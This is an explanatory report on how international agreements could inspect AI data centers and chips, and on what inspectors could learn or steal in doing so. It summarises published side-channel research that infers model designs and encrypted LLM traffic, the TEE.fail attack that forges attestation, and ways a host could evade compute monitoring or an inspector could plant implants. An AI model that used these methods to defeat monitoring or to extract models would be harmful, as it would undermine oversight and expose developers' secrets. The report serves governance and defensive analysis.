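# Inspecting AI Chips and Data Centers: Espionage Risks and Limits on Exporting Inspection Data

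## What inspections of AI computing would check, and where proposals stand

AI developers train and run their largest models in data centers that hold thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the large matrix calculations these models require. Governments that agree to limit or declare their AI development may want to inspect each other's data centers to check compliance, as they have done for decades with missile bases and chemical plants. The host, which is the state or company whose facility is inspected, would admit an inspecting party to check a particular claim, for instance that nobody on the site has trained a model above an agreed size. The inspecting party could be a rival state or an international body. Such inspections exist only in proposals so far, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

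### Why the proposals start from computing power

Building an AI model takes computing power, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, which a state can easily copy or hide, but chips are harder to hide. A company building a leading model needs thousands of them, wired into a cluster so that they can work on one task, and a cluster of that size needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, monitoring computing power is the most straightforward of the possible limits on advanced AI because data centers and their power sources are visible. Once a state has identified the data centers, an agreement could compel their operators to produce logs of what the machines did. A monitoring body could also follow new chips from a small number of factories, because Taiwan produces most of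 the world's AI chips.

Negotiators care about what a model can do, and computing power is only a proxy for that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict them before training. The proxy also gets worse over time because algorithms improve. By an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same assurance, a rule that exempts clusters of 16 chips today would have to lower that threshold to about five chips next year and two the year after. Largely for this reason, they would also restrict AI research.

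Other proposals set a much higher threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That threshold exempts smaller projects, but inspections would miss anything dangerous that a small cluster can do.

### The draft agreement of 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty, with a commentary on its articles, to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence before researchers know how to do it safely. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It is useful even to readers who don't share their view of the danger, because it gives numbers and deadlines for matters that most proposals leave open.

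The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. An Executive Council, initially made up of only these two countries, would decide by consensus and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body with a Director-General would coordinate chip tracking, checks on chip use and controls on research. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Both would also continue to verify compliance themselves, because neither would rely on an international staff alone.

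The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training. It bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup>. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers must submit a report in advance, including all the training code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are on site. Smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned its training run.

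Similar rules apply to the hardware. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility. Each state has 120 days to gather these chips and submit a register with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

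Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. As precedents, they cite the 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, under which the parties carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. They caution that these precedents show that states can agree to such measures but do not show that the measures would work for AI.

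### Four things to check

Suppose a data center holds 100,000 AI chips, each as fast as an H100. Most of the site serves commercial customers, and one hall does defense work. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At half that speed, the site's chips would together reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than six hours, while sixteen chips would take four years. The draft can therefore leave very small clusters alone, but a large one could violate the limit within hours.

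An inspecting party might only want to know where the chips are, in which case it would compare the register with the chips in the racks. Even small errors would matter. If the host of the example site had secretly moved one chip in a hundred to another building, those 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in a little over three weeks.

Whether a declared site is doing prohibited training is harder to determine. Scher and colleagues would begin by distinguishing training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model to answer users. Visits every three months cannot do this at a site that can break the rule in an afternoon, and they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Inspectors could also check whether the workloads the host declares, meaning the jobs it ran on the cluster, account for all the computing the chips did. This check would have to be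 very exact, because a single run at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit is less than one percent of a month's work at the example site, and a measurement error of that size would hide it. A higher limit would make the task easier.

Some rules concern what was run, regardless of the amount of computing. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test new frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. To check compliance, inspectors must establish which model, data and code the host really used, then get test results for that model rather than for a less dangerous one prepared for the inspection. This exposes much more about the host's work than measuring the amount of computing does.

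Finally, some sites may be undeclared. Full access to the example site cannot rule out a second, undeclared one. The search for such sites happens mostly outside the declared ones, and Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, electricity consumption, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues used the existing literature and 18 expert interviews to sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer relies on different equipment or people, so a host who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

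| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared workload | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
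| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show roughly how much computing took place | Analysis probably needs a separate set of computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Results depend on how many people are in on a violation, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
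| National intelligence | Each state uses human sources, cyber operations and signals collection | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The last row overlaps with what arms-control treaties call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing used to check compliance. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers, and a less robust one. Several layers also depend on visits by inspectors, though these visits are not a separate layer. Inspectors whom both sides accept have to install the taps and meters, then return to check that nobody has tampered with them.

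Baker and colleagues judge that any one layer could verify compliance by itself once its technology is fully developed. They also expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programs could start with little preparation. More than a year later, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reaches much the same view in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He argues that with today's tools, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, while better tools would let the data centers switch back on. If he is right, the owners of the example site would have to accept monitoring equipment or leave their chips idle under such a treaty.

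Inspectors could also use all of this access for espionage. An inspector who counts chips learns how much computing power the host could mobilize in a crisis, and a tap on a training run's traffic may pick up enough to help a rival copy the model. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information, and Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the drawbacks of their own plan.

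### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has publicly accepted reciprocal inspections of its AI chips or data centers. The United States and China have agreed only to talk.

The talks date from the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the planned discussion of AI safety among the summit's most important results, but adds that competition over chips, talent and military uses leaves the discussion exposed to disputes about access and verification. Some pressure for verification has come from industry. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI.

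The government's own proposal was more modest. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The American side kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them.

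According to the American account, Xi's visit to the White House later that month produced two commitments. The first was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. The second was a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese account referred to continuing dialogue and keeping AI under human control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that neither commitment includes any means of verification or enforcement. She classifies them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to try to become more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

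Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. Inspecting chips would not help much, since the promise concerns who gives an order, not what a data center computes. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December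 at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The present talks will not necessarily lead to inspections. The article in War on the Rocks cites the nuclear test-ban negotiations of 1963, which failed to produce a comprehensive ban. The resulting treaty excluded underground tests, the only category that required intrusive verification. An AI agreement could likewise cover only what each side can observe from outside.

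Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They ask how negotiators can turn broad governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and they set out three complementary approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the labels, the first relies on people reviewing what a developer does, the second on technical evidence about a particular computation, and the third on monitoring built into chips and data centers. That would be a different division from the six layers of Baker and colleagues. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research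 and testing, along with the involvement of public authorities and industry.

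## What an inspector could learn beyond compliance

An inspection of an AI data center would yield collateral information, meaning anything the inspecting party learns beyond the fact it came to check. Some of this is avoidable, since an inspector who has come to count chips does not need to see the visitors' log. In other cases, the inspector cannot check compliance without learning something secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, gives the example of an agreement that keeps a certain weapon off military bases. To check it, each side must know where the other's bases are, and could use that information to target them. The article calls this general problem the transparency-security trade-off. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it the central political challenge for some of the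 AI agreements they examine, partly because they expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work.

The trade-off is most severe where permitted and forbidden work can happen in the same building. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) contrasts missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many unrelated trade secrets. A large AI cluster is about as easy to find as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and the military.

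### Ten kinds of evidence

Most of what an inspector might ask to see has some military value and some commercial value, though rarely in equal measure.

| Evidence | What it proves about compliance | Military value | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and models | The racks match the register | Computing power the state could mobilize; dependence on particular suppliers | Size, age and cost of the company's stock |
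| Interconnect layout (which chips are wired together, and how fast) | Whether the chips could carry out a forbidden run as one cluster | Bottlenecks; switches whose loss would split the cluster | Network design; the largest model the company can train efficiently |
| Building plans | No hidden rooms or cable routes | Entrances, guard posts, position of any defense hall | Plans for expansion |
| Power and cooling | Roughly how much computing took place | Transformers, generators and pumps whose loss would stop the site | Electricity costs; start and end of large jobs |
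| Network traffic | The chips ran the declared jobs | Which outside bodies exchange data with the site, and when | How the developer divides a model among chips; what customers use it for |
| Utilization logs | Declared jobs account for the chips' time | Spare capacity; frequency of outages | Schedule of experiments; customer demand |
| Code | The developer trained the model as declared | Software flaws useful for a cyberattack | Training methods |
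| Training data | The run used permitted data | Intelligence sources, if the data come from a defense user | Data suppliers and selection methods |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Inspectors tested the model that the host really uses | A copy to use, or to search for weaknesses | The whole product of the training budget |
| Staff interviews | People's accounts agree with the records | Who does defense work, and who might be open to recruitment | Unpublished plans and practical know-how |

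Checking a cap on chip numbers requires little information beyond the first three rows of the table, so it exposes the host mainly to military spying. Checking a rule that developers must test their models gives inspectors access to the code, data and weights, where most of the commercial secrets are. Weights are valuable to both military and commercial spies, and a government that obtained them could use the model for its own forces without paying to train it.

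### What a military planner would want

Daley names four things a monitor could learn while checking whether a training run stayed below a limit. Three are military: how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities support national-security work. The fourth is how a leading laboratory organizes its training.

Suppose 8,000 of the 100,000 chips at the example site are in the defense hall. The logs for the other 92,000 show 60,000 answering customers' requests and 32,000 running research jobs, which the company could stop within an hour. A rival who saw those logs would know that the government could go from 8,000 chips to 40,000 in an afternoon without cutting off any customers. If the rival had also seen the cabling, and the links between the halls were slow, the rival would know that the 40,000 chips could not work efficiently on one large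 task.

Data centers have also become targets. On March 1, 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes damaged the structures, interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* adds that a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and that Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets.

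Iran did this without inspecting anything. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that the largest AI sites have known addresses and draw hundreds of megawatts. An inspection would therefore add little to what a rival knows about where they are. It would add more about small sites, because the register in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would include small military clusters that a satellite analyst would never notice.

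Inspectors who walk through the plant would learn which cooling systems, transformers and generators have backups. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling such equipment. Inspectors may also learn which hall does defense work. That work could affect the legal status of the whole site in a war, and Defense.info argues that keeping commercial and military workloads together becomes a liability once a facility contributes meaningfully to military activity. Confirming that the defense hall exists may harm the owners of the example site more than revealing any detail about it.

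### What researchers have inferred from power, heat and traffic

A competitor would be more interested in how a laboratory trains its models. An inspector could learn this by reading the code, but researchers have shown that much can also be inferred from side channels, the physical or statistical traces a computation leaves, such as its power use or the timing of its messages.

The most relevant result for inspections comes from *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which describes a diagnostic tool built for a commercial platform where tenants rent chips to train language models. The tenants keep their set-ups private, which makes it hard for the operator to find out why a job is slow. The tool uses records of which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the data themselves. From one minute of records, it identified the training jobs, and how each job divided its work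 among machines, with 100 percent accuracy. It also reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues worked with the operator and knew the network's physical layout, but an inspecting party with a chip register, a cabling plan and network taps would be in much the same position.

Power and heat readings can reveal a model's design. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used readings available to any ordinary user of an Nvidia graphics processor, or GPU. It identified a model's family from two minutes of readings with more than 89 percent accuracy on average. It also classified the number of layers and attention heads, two basic features of a model's design, with 100 percent accuracy. Most of the tests ran on one type of data-center chip, the A40. The models were small and public, and the researchers had already recorded readings from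 every candidate model. A power meter for a whole building would combine the power use of thousands of chips and reveal much less. But if inspectors want finer power data to catch smaller violations, that data would be closer to what *Energon* used.

Stealing the weights this way is far harder. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network by measuring electromagnetic emissions right next to a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia processor for robots and similar devices. In what they describe as an exploratory analysis, they also detected leakage through glass from a desktop graphics card running a language model 100 centimeters away, roughly the distance at which an inspector would walk past a rack.

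Three of the *Kraken* researchers then helped write a much more skeptical paper, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect measurements and counted how many power recordings it would need. Recovering the key of AES, a standard encryption method, took fewer than ten, while a working approximation of an eight-layer image classifier took 5,000 and an 11-layer one took 20,000. For ResNet-18, a classifier that is tiny by today's standards, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million. They conclude that nobody has yet shown how to recover a full set of exact weights under realistic conditions.

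An approximate copy of a model is much easier to get than an exact one, and might be enough for a thief. But the number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the depth of the network, and leading models have many more layers than ResNet-18. This evidence suggests that a host that allows power meters should worry more about revealing its model designs and timetable than its weights.

Traffic between a data center and its users also leaks information, because encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the messages. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognize questions about the legality of money laundering sent to 28 commercial language models. For 17 of the models, the attack scored above 98 percent on a measure where 100 means perfect separation of those questions from others. It scored lower, between about 71 and 84 percent,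 on Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models. McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the subject, an eavesdropper could still pick out between 5 and 20 percent of those conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. Providers have since introduced some countermeasures, but none of the three that McDonald and Bar Or tested stopped the leak completely.

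Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, inferred more general facts from the same kind of traffic. They could tell which of ten models had produced an encrypted reply 97.7 percent of the time, and which of six categories the user's request fell into 76.7 percent of the time. For teams of AI agents, they could tell with up to 90.7 percent accuracy which of ten tasks, including coding, research and contract analysis, the team was doing. Some signal remained even when they could observe only one agent. If the defense hall at the example site served intelligence analysts, an inspector's tap on its outgoing line might show what sort of work they were doing.

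These last figures come from small open models on the researchers' own server, and the eavesdropper always chose from a known list. Real traffic is messier, and a laboratory's unreleased model would not be on an eavesdropper's list. But an inspection agreement could remove part of that protection. If the host must declare its workloads, the inspecting party regularly receives recordings labeled with the workloads that produced them, which is the data needed to build such a classifier.

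### Protected chips in the wrong hands

Many plans for protecting the host's secrets depend on confidential computing. The hardware encrypts data in memory and keeps the machine's own operating system from reading it during processing. On recent Nvidia systems, this protects a model's weights, its users' prompts and its answers, both in memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The hardware also issues an attestation, a signed statement that lets a remote party check that the machine is genuine and running in its protected mode.

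In 2025 several teams broke these protections on machines they could physically touch. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors that uses less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it secondhand. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers extracted secret attestation-signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully trustworthy. With these keys, they could pass Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU jobs with no protection. The attacker also needs control of the core of the operating system. The attack then takes three minutes, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

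Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this type as out of scope. Intel repeats this position in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out mitigations. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) judges that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026 and proposes certificates that prove which organization manages a machine, so that users can choose an organization that guards its building well.

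That would help a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts, but rivals under a treaty may have no organization they both trust. The attack requires control of the software and time alone with the machine. An escorted inspector would have trouble getting these, but whoever runs the building has both. If that is the host, it could run a forbidden job and still pass the attestation check. The host's model may also have been sent to a verification cluster, a small set of secured computers for rerunning declared jobs. If the inspecting party has physical control of that cluster, it could steal the model. Even with confidential computing, the two sides would therefore still have to decide who guards the machines.

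### How harmless reports add up

Even if a host hands over only summaries, an inspector could learn a lot from a few totals. Jiang and colleagues mention that training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 16,384 H100 chips 54 days, or about 21 million chip-hours. At half the chips' peak speed, that is about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, about $42 million. An inspector could therefore estimate a project's size and cost from a log with no code, data or model name.

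Daley is concerned with what such reports could reveal as they accumulate. A series of aggregate attestations may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and patterns in chip availability and outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst could compare even a narrow compliance report with power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements to estimate when the next model is due or how much computing power the state could mobilize.

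For instance, suppose that in March the owner of the example site gives notice, as the draft agreement requires, that it will move 20,000 chips into one hall. In April, satellite images show new cooling units on the roof, and the company advertises for people to test finished models. From early May the hall's power use stays high and level for eight weeks, then drops. A rival could reasonably conclude that the company has finished a large training run and will release a new model within months. Only the notice and the power readings came from the agreement. The rival could have collected the rest anyway, but would have found it much harder to interpret without them. An official who reviewed each report separately before sending it would have found nothing wrong with either.

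The danger also grows after the data have left the country. Daley warns that the host must consider what a rival could infer from stored data using both current and future AI systems. He expects a cycle in which a host that fears such inferences restricts its data, leaving the inspecting party less certain about compliance, so it asks for more access. Better analysis can make the cycle worse, because the tools that detect a forbidden run also extract more information from records of permitted runs.

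Daley does not measure this effect, and his examples are hypothetical. The experiments on individual traces make his examples plausible, but none tested what an intelligence agency could do by combining inspection reports with years of satellite images and job advertisements.

### Devices left behind

Besides carrying information out, an inspector could bring something in, such as a hidden transmitter, a replacement part or altered firmware (the built-in software that controls a component). Such an implant could go on collecting information for years after the visit, and whoever controls it might also use it to damage the site in a crisis.

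*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes how little effort spying might take in data centers where American and Chinese companies rent space in the same building, sometimes one rack apart. A tenant or technician with regular access could get past door cards, cameras and access logs, plant surveillance equipment nearby, or swap an ordinary component for one that sends information elsewhere. Short-term contractors regularly replace servers in such buildings. An inspector would usually have less time than a contractor and be accompanied more often, but would have a government's resources and a legal right to enter.

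The most obvious place to hide an implant is in the inspectors' own equipment. Network taps and power sensors have to stay on site next to the chips, and the inspecting party will want a say in how they are built. Baker and colleagues therefore call for extensive vetting of these devices and tight limits on what they can do. Even an unfounded suspicion could be expensive, because a host that cannot rule out an implant may feel obliged to examine or replace equipment in every room the inspectors entered.

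Some hosts may already be badly exposed to espionage. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone's team visited a data center run by a leading American technology company with former special forces members who specialize in cyberespionage. The team told TIME that even the most advanced sites under construction were probably vulnerable, and that some might be impossible to retrofit. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also describes these sites as tempting targets for Chinese and Russian theft or sabotage. If that is right, it makes sense to compare the extra risk from inspections with a risk that is already high, though a government would struggle to defend admitting a rival's officials on those grounds.

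### Staff as a target

People remember things that an exit search won't find, and they can be approached again later. An inspector who interviews staff to check whether the logs were falsified also learns who understands the training system, who works in the defense hall and who is unhappy with the company. Whistleblower programs make this problem worse, because a foreign intelligence service would find a protected channel to the staff very useful.

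Hosts have good reason to assume that some inspectors are intelligence officers. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, US and Soviet arms-control inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, and both governments quietly accepted it. This is evidence that inspectors collected information, but it doesn't show that they recruited anyone. Still, an officer who spends several days with the same engineers is well placed to do both. Recruitment is also harder for the host to detect than a planted device, because the approach may come a year later, at a conference in a third country.

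### One day at the example site

Suppose six inspectors spend a day at the example site. They have come to compare the register with the chips in the commercial halls, and the host has closed the defense hall to them. Nobody breaks a rule, and nobody takes a photograph or touches a machine. One of the six is a well-briefed intelligence officer, who would go home with notes on the following:

- Which power lines feed the site, where the transformers and generators are, and whether the cooling plant has a spare pump. Satellite images already show some of this, but not the makers' plates on the equipment, which give its capacity.
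- The number of guards at the gate, and what they check.
- The exact mix of chips in the commercial halls, along with the stock of spares and a pile of failed units waiting for collection. From these the officer can estimate how often chips break down and how long the site could run if imports stopped.
- The cabling between racks and between halls, which sets the size of the largest single job the site can run.
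- A control-room screen, visible from the corridor for a few seconds, with the power use of each hall. Two halls rise and fall with the working day, so they probably serve customers. A third has been level since the previous week, which suggests a training run.
- Customers' names on locked cages, and a supplier's name on crates at the loading dock.
- The names and jobs of four engineers from the interviews. One of them mentioned that half the team had been moved to a new project.
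- The questions that the host's lawyer refused to answer.

The officer can also work out how many chips the defense hall holds without visiting it. The register lists 100,000 chips for the site and the inspectors counted 92,000 in the commercial halls, so the defense hall holds 8,000. Leaving the defense hall off the register would do little to hide this, because the officer could estimate the number from the site's power use. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the commercial halls should draw about 129 megawatts. If the meter for the whole site reads 140 megawatts, the remaining 11 correspond to about 8,000 chips.

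The inspecting party also could not agree to ignore the hall, because 8,000 chips running at half speed would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days.

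## Sorting information and sites before anyone visits

The host of the example site could have hidden much of what was on the officer's list by deciding in advance what the inspectors needed. They did not have to walk past the control room or the loading dock to count chips. The host could not have hidden the size of the defense hall and would have done better to declare it. Both sides therefore need to agree before the first visit on what the inspecting party will learn and in what form.

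### Four ways to handle an item

Chemical inspectors already sort information in this way. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, often at commercial plants that have trade secrets. In its confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017) distinguishes between information that inspectors need, unrelated information that the host shows them to prove compliance or reveals by accident, and unrelated information that the host refuses to show. Inspectors may not record sensitive, unrelated facts that they learn by accident. The host can usually keep site plans, process diagrams and customer lists at the plant, where inspectors read them during the visit.

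AI inspections need a further category, because some of the evidence is both necessary and too sensitive for a foreign inspector to look at. The traffic inside a training cluster is an example. For sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues propose more automated checks and less physical access. Combining their idea with the chemical rules gives a four-way scheme, which is a synthesis and does not appear in this form in any of these sources:

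- **Declared:** the host hands over the information in writing, and the inspecting party keeps it.
- **Seen on site:** inspectors look at the information but take away no copies or notes, only their conclusion.
- **Checked by machine:** equipment that both sides accept examines the information and reports an agreed result, such as pass or fail.
- **Withheld:** the inspecting party gets nothing.

The host can first withhold any item that the inspecting party doesn't need to check the agreed claim. If an item is necessary but would do no harm if a rival had it, the host declares it. If an item is both necessary and harmful, whether a person or a machine should inspect it depends largely on how easily a person could remember it. An inspector can safely read 100,000 serial numbers on a screen because nobody can memorize that many, but could learn at a glance that an intelligence agency is a customer.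 For an American host, export-control law may also restrict what a foreign inspector can see, even if the agreement permits it.

Suppose the agreement, like Scher and colleagues' draft, bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires prior approval for any run above 10<sup>22</sup>. The host of the example site might sort its information as follows.

| Item | Commercial halls | Defense hall |
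|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and models | Declared | Total declared; models and serial numbers checked by machine |
| Interconnect layout | Link speeds declared; cabling seen on site | Link speeds checked by machine; layout withheld |
| Building plans | Seen on site | Outer walls, doors and cable entries seen on site; interior withheld |
| Power and cooling | Checked by machine | Checked by machine |
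| Network traffic | Checked by machine | Checked by machine |
| Utilization logs | Seen on site | Checked by machine |
| Code and training data | Seen on site for runs that need approval | Withheld, provided the hall does no such runs |
| Model weights | Withheld, or checked by machine if the agreement requires model tests | Withheld |
| Staff interviews | Answers about compliance recorded; everything else withheld | No interviews, but staff can still use the whistleblower channel |

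The entry for training data in the commercial halls follows the draft closely. A developer who wants approval for a training run must give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the data. The access must be logged to show who looked at what, and the data must be protected against copying. Staff may read the data at the training facility or through a secure system the body has approved. Inspectors may not take away any data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues want these rules to protect health and banking records, trade secrets and classified material. A developer can refuse access, but the technical body can then decline to approve the run.

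The owners of the defense hall could accept that bargain and keep their data secret by never training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The hall could still run finished models but could do little training, because 8,000 chips at half speed reach that limit in about 42 minutes.

The draft protects model weights less well. The technical body can request copies of a model during and after an approved run, and another article requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Read literally, the two provisions would give each government the other's approved models. The sharing requirement also covers declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, so a host could not count on the technical body to remove anything sensitive and would have to do all its sorting before handing anything over.

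### Confidentiality levels and blurred coordinates

Information that the host hands over needs a label so that recipients know how carefully to guard it. The OPCW uses three levels. The table's last column lists what might belong in each level at an AI site.

| OPCW level | Harm if the information leaks | Examples in the chemical policy | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the convention | General reports on verification, routine correspondence | Number of visits per year |
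| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished production technology | Chip register for commercial halls |
| Highly protected | Serious damage to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples, site plans, customer lists | Total for the defense hall, approved training code |

The state that supplies the information chooses its confidentiality level. If the state sends something that looks confidential without a level, the Director-General assigns a provisional one and asks the state to confirm it. States have a lot of freedom in choosing, because the OPCW lists the same annual declarations as possible examples at all three levels. But if the convention entitles other members to a declaration, they receive it whatever its level, and no state may use confidentiality to conceal a violation.

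Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, much of the detail is in agreements for individual facilities, which specify which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, what stays on site and how they may use instruments. Under an AI agreement, each facility's agreement could include a table like the one for the example site.

Confidentiality labels would protect the host less under Scher and colleagues' draft than they do in chemical inspections. The draft's technical body would forward everything to both rivals, whereas OPCW staff are bound by secrecy agreements and may not pass what they learn to any state without authorization. A label could still keep the information from third countries, competitors and the public.

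Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates and diagrams of their missile bases, but they did so in a separate agreement that they kept from the public. The Soviet Union wanted this secrecy, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States did not normally classify such information about its own sites.

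The Soviets also worried that precise coordinates might have military value to the Americans. The parties therefore gave most positions only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, roughly one nautical mile, according to another American analysis hosted by FAS. If the inspecting side could not distinguish two similar-looking sites that close together, it could ask for clarification or more precise coordinates.

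An AI register could blur the position of a small military cluster in the same way, since inspectors only need enough detail to identify the right building. Blurring chip counts would be riskier, because a host that rounded its total to the nearest thousand could hide up to 500 chips, enough to complete a forbidden run in about six and a half weeks.

### Keeping military and commercial computing apart

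Sorting is easier if sensitive and ordinary work do not share a building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend keeping AI chips away from other computers, and AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities. Other computers would make measurements such as the site's power use harder to interpret. On a military base, inspectors might also learn secrets unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart rate both separations as highly feasible within one or two years.

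Suppose the meters at the example site have an error of two percent. On the main meter, which reads 140 megawatts, that is 2.8 megawatts, as much as 2,000 chips use. If the defense hall has a separate power supply with its own meter, the same percentage error equals the power used by only about 160 chips. But if the hall also contains a large ordinary database that draws five megawatts, inspectors who see only the meter could mistake the database for about 3,600 AI chips.

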